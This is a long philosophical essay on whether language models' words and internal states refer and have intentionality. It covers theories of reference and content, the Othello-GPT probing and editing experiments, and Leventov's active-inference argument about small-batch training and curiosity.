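Gareth Evans thought that Kripke's condition was not enough. His example was "Madagascar", which once named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and applied the name to the island. Although he meant to use the name as others did, its reference changed. Evans later proposed that each name has a naming practice, a body of information that a community associates with the name's bearer. Producers deal with the bearer directly and can add to the information or correct it. Consumers take up the information and use the name without having met the bearer, as everyone alive today does with "Aristotle".

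Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that language models are consumers. On this account, the people who live in Burundi, trade with it or map it keep the name attached to the country, and a model can use the name because it has absorbed the information that goes with it. As evidence he cites tests in which models had to label the names in a text, such as the person, place and organisation in "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS". BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 gave promising results without special training for the task. Grindrod thinks sceptics are right that something is missing, because a model, unlike a human being, is never a producer. But a person who has only read about Burundi lacks the same thing, and nobody denies that her word refers.

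Evans required speakers to intend to take part in a particular naming practice, mainly because many names have several bearers. Grindrod drops this requirement and points instead to Eliot Michaelson's proposal that later events can settle what an earlier word referred to. If a model writes "Georgia" and goes on to discuss Tbilisi, the word referred to the country and not the American state. If nothing suitable follows, as with a one-word answer of "Georgia" to a vague question, the word's reference remains unsettled.

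Grindrod also uses Ruth Millikan's account of language, which resembles her account of the beaver's warning slap. People keep reproducing a word or a type of sentence because it does something useful for both speakers and hearers. Statements, for example, have the function of giving hearers beliefs, which they do by corresponding to how things are. A particular use of a word has its meaning if the word's function helps to explain why somebody or something reproduced it on that occasion. No particular mental state is required. If an ant crawling across a beach happens to trace an English sentence, the trail doesn't meet this condition, because the function of the words doesn't help to explain it. Grindrod argues that a model writes "Burundi" because its training registered the factors that lead people to use the word.

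He denies this of a bigram model, a program that chooses each word based only on the word before it. But such a program also prints "plays" after "wrote" because people found that combination useful, so the function of the words contributes something to its output. The difference seems to be a matter of degree, and Millikan's theory, as Grindrod applies it, includes no threshold for how much of a word's function an output has to reflect.

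### What the designers wanted

Wheeler agrees with Koch and Grindrod that a model's words can refer, but he thinks the reference comes from the people who built it. In one of his examples, he and his son, who are both called Samuel, share an email account, and a bank's computer sends them messages addressed to "SAMUEL". Nobody at the bank is thinking of either man, yet each message refers to one of them because the bank and its customers set up the system for that purpose. Similarly, when Wheeler's thermostat displays 70.3 degrees Fahrenheit, the display is true or false because somebody designed the device to show the temperature. He argues that ChatGPT's sentences are also true or false because its developers designed it to give true and relevant answers. If an identical network came into existence by accident, with no training on human writing, he thinks its outputs would be neither true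 nor false.

This account suits the question-answering system better than the bare model. Developers who sell a chatbot want its answer "Burundi" to a question about Africa to be correct, whereas pretraining only trains a model to predict text. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use a similar contrast as an objection. Suppose one team builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another team builds the same model as a chatbot. On the designers' account, only the second team's model might produce meaningful text, though both print the same sentences, which Lederman and Mahowald find odd. Wheeler could accept this result, since identical dials can be a gauge in one place and an ornament in another, but would then have to accept that "Burundi" from the same network refers for one team and not for the other.

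### A bat in the window

Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject all attempts to manage without an intention on the model's part. Their argument has two premises:

1. A particular use of an expression has a literal meaning only if whoever produces it has certain intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models do not have these attitudes.

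It follows that the outputs of language models have no literal meaning. To support the first premise, Hattangadi and Schoubye describe a woman, Sita, who says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she believes she has seen the flying mammal. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sporting equipment, and they take her to be talking about that. Hattangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false. If that is correct, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had no good reason to interpret her that way.

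They then extend the argument to all words. The marks in an English sentence could have belonged to endlessly many other languages, so something has to connect a speaker with one set of conventions. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in Britain and footwear in Canada, and the speaker's intention determines which kind of English she is using. Such intentions need not be conscious. Sita has separate concepts for the animal and the equipment, and for her to intend the animal, it is enough that her concept of the animal explains why she spoke.

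Hattangadi and Schoubye support the second premise by examining how a model processes text. It splits text into tokens that often do not match words, and it gives "bat" the same numbers whether the text is about animals or sport. It learned to predict tokens, so if it has any implicit beliefs, they are about tokens. When somebody asks Sita the way from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers trains and stations, whereas a model can use only stored information about sequences of tokens.

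The claim about "bat" is true only where text enters the network, before the layers revise each token's numbers. In Grindrod's example, "bank" ends up with different numbers in a text about rivers than in one about money. A model can therefore have different numbers for the two kinds of bat, and this can affect what it writes. Hattangadi and Schoubye's stronger reply is that any set of numbers allows endlessly many interpretations, and that the same type of network can process proteins or brain scans. But the firing of neurons allows many interpretations too. Hattangadi and Schoubye assume that Sita's concept is about the animal, and without an account of what makes it so, it is hard to rule out that something similar gives content to a state of the model.

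Hattangadi and Schoubye's objection to the chain account does not depend on these details. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2021) proposed that a name in a system's output denotes the main causal source of the information that training associated with the name. Hattangadi and Schoubye reply that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the main source of what the training text contains under that name, then on this proposal a chatbot that tells some other Muhammad his credit score has referred to the boxer. This is a good reason to doubt that a name's history is enough on its own to determine what the name refers to. The objection matters less for "Burundi", which has one dominant use.

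People learn facts from chatbots, so Hattangadi and Schoubye also have to explain how text they consider meaningless can inform anyone. They argue that readers give it "ersatz meaning". A reader pretends that a competent English speaker produced the text and chooses the interpretation from which she can expect to learn most. Suppose she asks whether any mammals can fly and the chatbot answers that a bat can. She takes "bat" to mean the animal, because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant and obviously false. Similarly, a reader who wants to know which country lies south of Rwanda takes "Burundi" as the name of a country and forms a true belief.

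This explains how readers interpret the text, but not why their interpretations are so often true. Someone who gave ersatz meaning to ants' trails would learn very little about Africa from them. A model's output must somehow depend on what people wrote about Burundi. Hattangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of a book is meaningful, because copying preserves the meaning the author gave the text. If a model is enough like a photocopier, its output may be meaningful for the same reason.

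### Photocopies of sentences nobody wrote

The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which transmit what people have already said. Lederman and Mahowald develop the comparison into a position they call bibliotechnism. On this view, models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and any meaning in their text is derivative, like the meaning of a photocopied page. Even if a page blows into a faulty copier and is duplicated by accident, the copy still means what the page's author meant. A model's text would have only derived intentionality, as maps and books do.

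A model writes sentences that appear nowhere in its training text, so bibliotechnism has to explain how a new sentence can have copied meaning. Lederman and Mahowald start with a program that picks single words at random from its training text. Each "Burundi" it prints is a copy of some writer's "Burundi" and refers to the country. But if the program happened to print "Burundi is south of Rwanda", they would judge the whole sentence meaningless, because only luck put the words together. They next imagine a program that replaces names in real sentences, which might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". Perhaps nobody ever wrote that sentence before, but it is false, so it must be meaningful. It is meaningful because the program reliably keeps the structure of the sentences it starts from.

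Large models do something less mechanical, and Lederman and Mahowald suggest that they preserve intelligibility. A string is intelligible in English if someone could understand it by following the conventions of English. Lederman and Mahowald ask what would happen if the training text were different, to find out whether a model's outputs depend on that text's intelligibility. Models trained on intelligible text nearly always produce intelligible text, but they would produce gibberish if they were trained on gibberish. So a model can copy its words from many writers and still inherit the intelligibility of their writing.

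Hattangadi and Schoubye object that this comparison changes too much at once, because gibberish also has different statistics. They imagine people whose language has English grammar but very different meanings, and whose text has exactly the same statistical patterns as ours. Training on that text would produce the same weights and outputs, so the model must respond to the patterns and not to intelligibility. However, a photocopier also responds only to dark marks on paper, and if these people copied a page of their language, the copy would mean what the page meant to them. The imaginary language shows that the meaning of the training text makes no difference inside the network, but the outputs could still inherit that meaning.

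### Marion Starlight

Copying can't explain how a newly invented name refers. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and relate some facts. ChatGPT described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy and played a critical part in the Revolution. It said Starlight grew paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction of 1794. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but no writer had used it for him before, so it couldn't have inherited its reference from an earlier use.

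In their second example, the object is new as well. A model draws a picture out of keyboard characters, names the parts, and uses those names to describe the picture. Nobody could have referred to the parts before, because they did not exist. Lederman and Mahowald think GPT-4 could easily do this task, given its known abilities.

If the new names refer and bibliotechnism is true, their reference must come from people in some other way. Lederman and Mahowald consider several possibilities. It could come from the people who gave feedback during training, but they expect that models without such feedback could do the task well enough too. The designers' general intentions might cover new names, just as a thermometer's maker intends it to show temperatures that nobody has yet thought of, but this again raises the problem of the two teams with the same model. The user may intend the new name to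 refer to whoever fits the description in the prompt, but a random process could produce the same prompt, and the answer would seem to refer just as well.

The remaining possibility, which they find the most promising, is that readers supply the reference. In Cappelen and Dever's version, words mean whatever would best increase an interpreter's knowledge. Lederman and Mahowald reply by imagining a frog that has evolved to croak only on nights before rain, and whose croak sounds like the English word "rain". A listener could learn about tomorrow's weather from the croak, but the frog has not used an English word.

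The problem disappears if the model has beliefs and intentions, because then it can introduce a name as people do, by intending to refer to someone with it. Interpretationists have a reason to think it does. Lederman and Mahowald's version of the interpretationist test requires that attributing beliefs and desires yield accurate, easily derived predictions across many circumstances. They imagine telling a model that Lu is a professor of French history. The model then says that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. In principle, the weights and the training text explain all of this, but nobody could work through that explanation, whereas attributing a belief about Lu easily predicts most of it. If the model makes up that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can also predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the way models use new names is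 some evidence that they have beliefs, desires and intentions in this undemanding sense, which requires neither consciousness nor much intelligence.

How much evidence "Marion Starlight" provides depends on whether the model had chosen anyone when it introduced the name. The facts it gave do not fully single out Robespierre, because Saint-Just and Couthon also sat on the Committee and went to the guillotine on the same day. To test this, one could stop the text just after the name and have the model continue it a hundred times. If some continuations described Robespierre and others Cleopatra, it would be hard to maintain that the model introduced the name intending to refer to Robespierre. If nearly all of them described Robespierre, attributing that intention to the model would let us predict something the text up to that point did not reveal. The picture is a better case because its parts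 are already there when the model names them.

Bibliotechnists can also deny that the new names refer, while keeping their account of everything else that models write. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this reply. If it is right, "Marion Starlight" refers to nobody, even if readers easily recognise Robespierre. The reply doesn't affect "Burundi", because people wrote that name before any model did.

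### Referring to Burundi and thinking of Burundi

Most of these accounts allow the word "Burundi" in a model's output to refer to Burundi, but few imply that the model was thinking of the country. Grindrod claims that models use words meaningfully, and not just in the derivative way that a photocopier does, but he does not think that pretraining gives them mental states with content. A network could learn to predict an elaborate artificial language whose words stood for nothing, presumably just as well. He also doubts that fine-tuning gives models such mental states.

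Freire, Nahon and colleagues raise this limit as an objection to Grindrod in their September 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. They argue that even if Millikan's theory is true and applies to language models, it leaves open whether a model connects words with the world intentionally, so it cannot justify attributing any mental property to the model. Grindrod could agree, since he never claimed that it does. They also describe him as relying on a correspondence between a model's internal states and the world, but in his account of Millikan the correspondence is between a sentence and the situation it describes. His argument therefore gives even less support than they suggest to the claim that a model has a thought about Burundi.

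An interpretationist can argue that a model believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda if attributing the belief explains enough of what it writes about lorries, borders and maps. Freire and colleagues reject this argument because they regard the intentional stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what a system is really like. Anyone who shares their view cannot infer from the finished sentence that the model has a thought about Burundi, even if every word in it refers. They would need evidence from inside the network, such as a state that carries information about Burundi's location and that the network uses when it answers.

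## A board the model never saw: Othello-GPT and internal representations

The best-known evidence of this kind comes from Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello and much smaller than a chatbot. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Emergent World Representations* and looked for a representation of the board in its internal activations.

Othello has 64 squares, and its discs are black on one side and white on the other. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc that black places on the ninth move may turn white on the fourteenth and black again on the nineteenth, so a list of moves does not show directly who holds which square.

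Li and colleagues gave a token to each of the 60 squares on which players can place discs (the four central squares start full). Their eight-layer network turned each move into a list of 512 numbers. It received no rules or picture of a board, and nothing in its design reflected that C4 is next to B4. They trained one version on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 games between human players. On new games, the first version's most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the version trained on human games and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorising whole games can't explain the first result, because another network, trained on games that never began with C5, one of black's four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02% on unfamiliar sequences.

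### Reading a square

A network might predict legal moves from regularities in the lists, without keeping track of the board. To find out, Li and colleagues used probes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some feature from a network's activations, which are the numbers inside the network as it processes an input. A linear probe for one square computes

p = softmax(Wx)

Here x is the list of 512 numbers after a given layer, and W contains three lists of 512 weights, one each for black, white and empty. For each list, the probe multiplies every number in x by the matching weight and adds the results to get a score. Softmax turns the three scores into probabilities, so scores of 4, 1 and 0 become about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. The researchers use the true boards to adjust W but leave the network unchanged.

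The linear probes did badly, getting about 20% of squares wrong even on the best layer, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer of their own, which can combine the numbers in more complicated ways, got only 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a worry about more powerful probes, which is that the probe, rather than the network, may have computed the board.

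Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the simple probes had failed because they used the wrong labels. When they replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" (the discs of the player about to move) and "yours" (the opponent's), a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so to recover its colour, a probe has to combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is. A linear probe can't do that because it only computes a weighted sum.

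An accurate probe is poor evidence of an internal board if the answer is easy to guess from the input. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) therefore calculated how well one could guess each square from a record of who placed which disc, without applying the rule that discs change colour. The guesses were right 80% of the time. A linear probe for black and white scored only 74%, so its accuracy could be explained without an internal board. With the "mine" and "yours" labels, the same kind of guessing reached 81% and the linear probe 99%. The network's activations therefore contain the results of the colour changes, which no single move in the list records.

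### Changing a square

The network might hold this information without using it. To test that, researchers alter the activations and see whether the next move changes as it should. Nanda and colleagues did this with a single addition at each layer:

x′ = x + αd

where d is the probe's list of weights for the desired state of a square, such as "mine", and α sets the size of the change. Li and colleagues had used a more laborious method, x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x, in which L measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired board. They repeated this small step until the probe reported the new board.

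In Li and colleagues' labelling, an Othello game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. If black opens on C5, the white disc on D5 lies between C5 and E5, so it turns black. White can now play C4, C6 or E6, and a probe should read D5 as "yours". A researcher can then push the activations towards "mine" for D5, as if that disc were white. On a board where it was white, C4 and E6 would still be legal, C6 would not, and B5, D3 and F5 would become legal. If the network uses its representation of D5, the probability of C6 should fall and the probabilities of B5, D3 and F5 should rise. The test is demanding because no legal game can produce this board, as every move must change the colour of at least one disc.

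Li and colleagues made 1,000 edits to ordinary positions and 1,000 to positions that legal play cannot reach. After each edit, they compared the network's most probable moves with the legal moves on the altered board, and counted the wrong moves included and the legal moves missed. The network averaged 0.12 errors for ordinary positions and 0.06 for unreachable ones, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 for its predictions without the edits. Nanda and colleagues' simple addition reduced the average from 2.72 to 0.10.

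### Legal moves from a patchy map

The computer scientist Andrew Ng cited the Othello experiments as evidence that "LLMs build world models", which he linked to a degree of understanding. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the network has a board representation that matters to its predictions, but argues that calling it a world model does not show that the network understands. Later experiments also cast doubt on how much of a world model the network has.

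Nanda and colleagues had already found that, from about the middle of a game, the right legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board did. When few squares remain empty, most of them are legal moves, so the network may be able to find them without first working out the whole board. It did use the board state in these positions, because edits to that state late in the game still worked, with an average of 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without them.

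*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) cites work by Jennifer Lin and colleagues suggesting that the network gets from board positions to moves using thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general principles. One such rule might be that B5 is legal if B5 is empty, C5 is "yours" and D5 is "mine". Such rules would make the network less like a person who understands what trapping a disc is. However, the rules take the state of the board as input, so they are not evidence that the network lacks a representation of the board.

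A more serious problem arises when different sequences of moves lead to the same position. A player with a coherent map of the board would allow the same next moves in each case. According to *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), Keyon Vafa and colleagues found in 2024 that the network trained on human championship games predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the experimenters replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The network trained on random games did not have these faults. So a network can choose a legal move about 95% of the time and still lack a coherent map.

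Even the better network is less reliable than its error rate of 0.01% suggests, because Li and colleagues counted only its most probable move. Cao and colleagues added up the probability it gave to all illegal moves and found that the total rose during the game to 7.1% at move 58. A program that picked moves at random according to the network's probabilities would therefore break the rules fairly often near the end of the game.

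Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral. With the full set of random games, all of them chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to 3–6%, and with human games it was 22–37%. They also learned mappings between the activations of different models, and found similarities of 69–97%. They treat this as a counterexample to the claim that a system with only one kind of input cannot solve Harnad's symbol grounding problem. But they compared the models with each other and not with a board, and two copies of Harnad's Chinese dictionary would also match perfectly without connecting their symbols to anything in the world.

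### Goldstein and Levinstein's five conditions

Goldstein and Levinstein use Othello-GPT as a case study in a wider argument that language models represent the world. They claim that a model's activations, and not just the text it prints, refer to things and can be true or false. They collect the conditions that the leading theories of representation impose, without defending any one theory, and argue that language models meet them all. They leave open whether models also have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

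On informational theories, a state must carry information about what it represents, and Goldstein and Levinstein cite the success of probes as evidence that this condition is met. Fodor's causal condition is that the state must help produce the system's behaviour, for which they cite the edits. They also discuss Fodor's condition that a representation's effects should resemble ordinary reasoning. Part of their evidence is an experiment in which GPT-4 judged whether improvised objects counted as, for example, a mop. Like human participants, GPT-4 gave more weight to an object's structure and how someone used it than to why someone had made it.

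Structural theories require the relations among a system's states to mirror the relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Goldstein and Levinstein cite experiments in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3, a model trained on text, grids of zeros containing a single 1, with examples that described the 1's position. After examples of only northerly and easterly positions, the model could also describe southerly and westerly ones. After examples that paired names of reds with their numerical colour codes, it could also match names and codes for blues. It could hardly have done this unless it had already learned from text how the directions, and the colours, relate to each other.

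The teleosemantic condition requires that a process of selection produced the representation. Training keeps changes to the weights that reduce the loss, much as natural selection keeps traits that help organisms reproduce. Unlike mutations, changes to the weights are not random, but Goldstein and Levinstein consider this difference irrelevant because both processes create a standard of success and failure.

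This last argument works better for Othello than for language. The random games are all legal, so a state that helps the network predict the next move does so by matching the position. Text from the web contains falsehoods, and training rewards a network for predicting them too. A state selected on such text might have the function of tracking what is true or of tracking what people tend to write, and showing that it has some function does not settle which. The evidence also comes from several models, and finding one condition satisfied in Othello-GPT and another in GPT-3 does not establish that any single state satisfies all of them. Goldstein and Levinstein say that the conditions come in degrees, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them to some extent.

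### The board or the moves?

If a state of Othello-GPT carries the information that D5 is black, it also carries the information that the moves so far belong to the enormous set of move sequences that leave D5 black. The rules guarantee that one is true whenever the other is. The indeterminacy problem is that this leaves it unclear why the state should be about the board, which the network never encountered, rather than the moves, which it did.

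Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a simpler version, in which the activations record only the history of moves and the probe computes the board from it. The edits are strong evidence against that version but not against the harder one, because changing the state for D5 from "yours" to "mine" also changes it from one set of lists to another, and both descriptions predict the same new moves.

The impossible boards give some support to the view that the network's states are about the board rather than the moves. No legal list of moves leads to the altered board in the D5 example, so a state that stood for all the lists leading to that whole board would stand for an empty set. Yet editing the states to match impossible boards still shifted the network's predictions to moves that would be legal on those boards. Someone who thinks the states are about moves can reply that each square has a separate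 state, which stands for its own set of lists, and that after the edit these sets merely have no list in common. This reply is consistent, but it is a much clumsier description than saying that the states represent a board.

Changing the rules would help further distinguish the possibilities. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes models trained on several versions of the game, in which the same moves lead to different boards. If a state in such a model followed the board when the rules changed but the moves stayed the same, it could not be just a record of the moves. It might still stand for the moves and the rules, which together determine the board in every version.

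If the state is about a board, we can still ask which one. The network's tokens correspond to squares only by convention, and *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) counts this convention among the principles that connect the moves to the game. Someone could assign the same tokens to 60 lamps that change colour by the same rules, and the network's states would fit the lamps equally well. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure alone doesn't determine what the state refers to, and suggest combining the structural condition with others.

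A causal condition might exclude the lamps. In the human games, players looked at real positions before choosing their moves, so a causal chain runs from those positions to the training data. Goldstein and Levinstein think such long chains may be enough, and add that a representation need not be caused by what it represents. A barometer can represent a coming storm because a fall in pressure causes both the reading and the storm. But a program generated the 20 million random games, and the nearest thing to a board behind them was presumably data in that program's memory. The network trained on these games therefore has a weaker causal connection to any real board than the network trained on human games, yet its internal board is more accurate. Li and colleagues' best probes misclassified 1.7% of squares in the network trained on random games and 9.4% in the one trained on human games.

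*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a comparison that makes the board interpretation seem irresistible. While two people are playing Othello, a creature starts to call out legal moves, and the players then find that it has arranged two kinds of seed in the exact pattern of their game. Anyone would conclude that the seeds stand for the discs, but this story includes an actual game for the seeds to represent, and the random games provide nothing similar.

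According to teleosemantics, a state represents what had to be the case for it to do its job. Later layers use the state for D5 to predict legal moves, and they succeed when it matches the square. In the worked example, a single change to D5 affected four moves, so one fact about the board explains success in several predictions. This gives some reason to think that the state represents the board. But belonging to the right set of lists would explain the same successes, just as "food" and "small dark moving thing" both explain why snapping fed the frog's ancestors. Nanda and colleagues raise a related doubt about interpretation in general. If the square root of a neuron's activation gave the distance between two objects, an interpreter could say that the neuron represented the distance in a complicated way or the square of the distance in a simple way.

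### What larger models add

There is some evidence from Othello that a larger network, or one with more training data, might develop a better internal map. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports earlier work in which a linear representation of the board appeared even in single-layer networks and became stronger in networks with more layers. Yuan and Søgaard found that larger versions of their models made fewer illegal moves, but this is evidence about the models' behaviour, not the accuracy of their internal representations. Training on random games produced a more accurate representation of the board than training on human games. The random games were over a hundred times as numerous, but they were also a different kind of game, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to quantity alone.

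The best-known results for language models come from Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who used linear probes to read the coordinates of named places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama 2. Garg checked how much of the geography could be predicted from the spelling of the names, using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Predictions from short runs of letters in a name, without a language model, had an R² of 0.61 for places around the world and 0.46 for places in the United States. The probes closed between 63% and 77% of the remaining gap to a perfect score, so the models had learned a good deal of geography that can't be predicted from the letters.

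The effect of size is much less clear. For places in New York City, the probe scored 0.22 on the version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights and 0.36 on the version with 70 billion. Predictions based only on the letters in the place names scored 0.33, with a margin of error from 0.29 to 0.37, partly because the names include boroughs and street numbers. The smaller model's score is below that range and the larger model's is inside it, so neither is good evidence of a map of the city. The improvement between them could come from better use of the names.

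Garg also rechecked probes by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark that read from a model's activations whether a statement is true. On statements such as that one number is larger than another, wording alone predicted the answer at least 97% of the time, so a probe could add almost nothing. A harder test is to train a probe on those statements and apply it to claims about what Spanish words mean. Predictions from wording were then no better than chance, while the probe was right 97% of the time. Something in the activations therefore distinguishes true statements from false ones across quite different subjects. This matters for the argument about selection because it suggests that training on text full of errors can still produce an internal state that tracks whether statements are true. The result does not show that this state becomes more accurate as models grow.

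If larger models do have more accurate maps, whether that is progress towards intentionality will depend on the theory of content. On an informational theory, it is progress if the improvement exceeds what the input already reveals. It is also progress on a structural theory, because the relations among the model's states would match the world more closely, although the lamps would remain a problem. On a conceptual role theory, the model would have to reason with its map, for instance by using the position of Burundi to work out which border a lorry crosses. Interpretationists would look for answers that stay consistent when a question takes a different form, a test that the network trained on human games failed.

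On Fodor's theory, greater accuracy would do little to give a model states that are about cities, because a larger model trained on the same text is still connected to cities only through the people who wrote it. Accuracy would do nothing on the view that all content comes from consciousness, since a precise map need not involve any experience. Teleosemantics also separates accuracy from content. Making a state that tracks places more accurate does not make it more about places, just as a fuel gauge accurate to the nearest litre is no more about petrol than one accurate to the nearest five litres. Size would matter on this theory if a larger network had a state with the function of tracking places and a smaller one did not.

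## Training on a very large number of small batches

Othello-GPT and Llama 2 developed their internal maps by predicting existing records. In 2023 Roman Leventov, who writes about AI safety, proposed that this kind of training could in principle also lead language models to show significant intentionality, if it used a huge number of small batches. He was replying to critics, including Shanahan, who held that a system that only predicts text cannot have communicative intent. By "intentionality" he therefore meant something close to having a purpose in communicating, which is narrower than being about something. He thought that existing models might already have traces of it, and that more of it would show up as curiosity.

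Leventov gave his reasons in an earlier essay, *Properties of current AIs and some predictions of the evolution of AI* (2022). They come from active inference, a theory of how living things perceive and act.

### One rule for perceiving and acting

In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit, who leads a research group on the alignment of complex systems, used the example of picking up a cup of tea to explain active inference to Filan. A woman's brain predicts that she will be holding the cup in a few seconds, but her hand is still empty. Her brain can remove the error by giving up the prediction or by moving her hand to pick up the cup. Active inference treats perception and action as two ways of reducing the same mismatch. Kulveit says that neuroscientists now largely accept that brains predict their sensory input, but that the extension to action is more controversial.

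Researchers call the quantity that such a system reduces its variational free energy:

F = −log p(o) + KL[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)]

Here o is what the system observes, s is the hidden state of the world that produced the observation, and q(s) is the system's current estimate of s. The term −log p(o) is large when the observation was improbable under the system's model. The KL term measures how far the current estimate is from the best one the model allows, and it is never negative. A system can lower F by improving its estimate, or by acting so that it observes something it expected. The loss in pretraining also has the form −log p, which is one reason language models look like candidates for the theory.

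The theory rests on the more general principle that anything that persists as a separate system must mostly stay in the states that are normal for it. *Active inference goes to school* illustrates this with human body temperature, which stays near 37°C. On Kulveit's account, evolution fixed the brain's expectation of that temperature. A person who gets cold can't stop expecting to be warm, so she puts on a sweater. Her expectation works like the customer's shopping list, because she corrects a mismatch by changing the world. Self-evidencing is acting in this way to confirm one's own model of what kind of thing one is.

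Active inference also gives an agent a reason to ask questions. According to *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex*, an agent chooses actions partly for their pragmatic value, meaning how useful their results are, and partly for their epistemic value, meaning how much uncertainty they remove. Suppose someone opens a conversation with "Make it like the blue one", and four readings of this message are equally likely. Finding out which is right removes ln 4, or about 1.39, nats of uncertainty. If the message had only one possible reading, asking about it would remove none. So an active inference agent should ask about the ambiguous message but answer a clear one directly.

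### A life measured in batches

Leventov asks what could count as time for a language model. After training, a model can't tell whether one conversation came before another unless someone adds the date to its input. Messages within a conversation do have an order, because the earlier ones are part of the input. Training changes the weights only between batches, so Leventov concludes that a model in training can distinguish only one batch from another, and that it experiences all the examples in a batch at once.

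He means "experiences" fairly literally, because he draws on a theory that equates being aware of something with having an internal feature for it. On that theory, a network with a feature for Burundi is aware of Burundi even if it was trained on large batches. Small batches are supposed to add an interest in finding things out.

A training program calculates the loss and changes the weights while the network is not running, so Leventov thinks the network cannot find the loss surprising. But it could find a prompt surprising if the prompt differed from everything in its training so far. He argues that active inference predicts that, given enough batches, the network will develop a feature that detects such prompts. He adds that this might require batches so small that training would become slower and more expensive.

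Leventov then expects surprising prompts to make the model's answers more random, as if someone had raised the temperature. Temperature is the number that every score is divided by before softmax, and raising it flattens the model's probabilities. A temperature of 2 would turn probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 into 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. He thinks varied answers to an unfamiliar kind of prompt would bring varied losses, which would help the model adapt faster. Once that kind of prompt had become familiar, the answers would become less random again.

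### Asking what the user meant

Leventov also proposed testing a chatbot for curiosity by giving it a message that is ambiguous or odd in a way that no one in its training data ever questioned. Experimenters might remove all dialogues with such messages from the training data, or keep only those in which people guessed at the meaning or ignored the message. If the chatbot asks the user what she meant, it cannot be copying a reply to that kind of message. Leventov would count the question as curiosity, since the model would be removing uncertainty before trying to give a suitable answer.

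If the curiosity appeared only after training on people's feedback, Leventov would treat it as weaker evidence for active inference, though not as irrelevant. Raters may prefer an assistant that checks what they want, and a model could learn to ask questions for that reason alone. Clarifying questions from commercial chatbots, which have nearly all had this training, are therefore poor evidence for his prediction.

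Even a base model could learn when to ask for clarification from its training text, since novels, interviews and forum threads are full of people asking each other what they mean. It could then apply the habit to a new kind of odd message. That would be ordinary generalisation, which would happen with large batches too, so the test wouldn't show that small batches were responsible. A better experiment would train two models on the same text in the same order, one with large batches and one with tiny ones. If only the model trained with tiny batches asked questions, batch size would be a plausible explanation.

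A single question would still be weak evidence that the model wanted to know anything, because someone could write a program that answers every tenth message with "Could you clarify?" An interpretationist would look for a wider pattern, in which the model asks about the point that is unclear, uses the reply, and doesn't ask when an earlier message has settled the matter. If it did this, attributing to it a wish to know what the user meant would predict its behaviour well.

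### What smaller batches change

A training set of 15 trillion tokens gives about 940,000 updates with batches of 16 million tokens, and 7.5 billion updates, 8,000 times as many, with batches of 2,000 tokens. The training text is the same in both cases, so it matters what the extra updates do.

Suppose the training set has only two documents, A and B. Let g_A(w) be the direction in which the loss on A rises fastest when the weights are w, and let η be the size of a step. If both documents are in one batch and the program adds up their effects, the new weights are

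w − η[g_A(w) + g_B(w)]

With one document per batch, they are

w − ηg_A(w) − ηg_B(w − ηg_A(w))

The only difference is that with small batches the program calculates the update for B using weights that A has already changed. This gives some sense to the idea that each batch is a separate moment, because the model has changed slightly by the time it processes B. For small steps the resulting difference in the final weights is tiny, roughly proportional to the square of the learning rate η.

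Developers also usually shuffle the documents, so training on A gives the model no information about what B will be. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) compares pretraining to overhearing conversations that jump every few minutes to another year, place and set of speakers. If the text were in date order, weights that had adapted to Monday's news would help predict Tuesday's, and small batches would let the model benefit sooner. Leventov's argument would be more plausible for a model trained this way.

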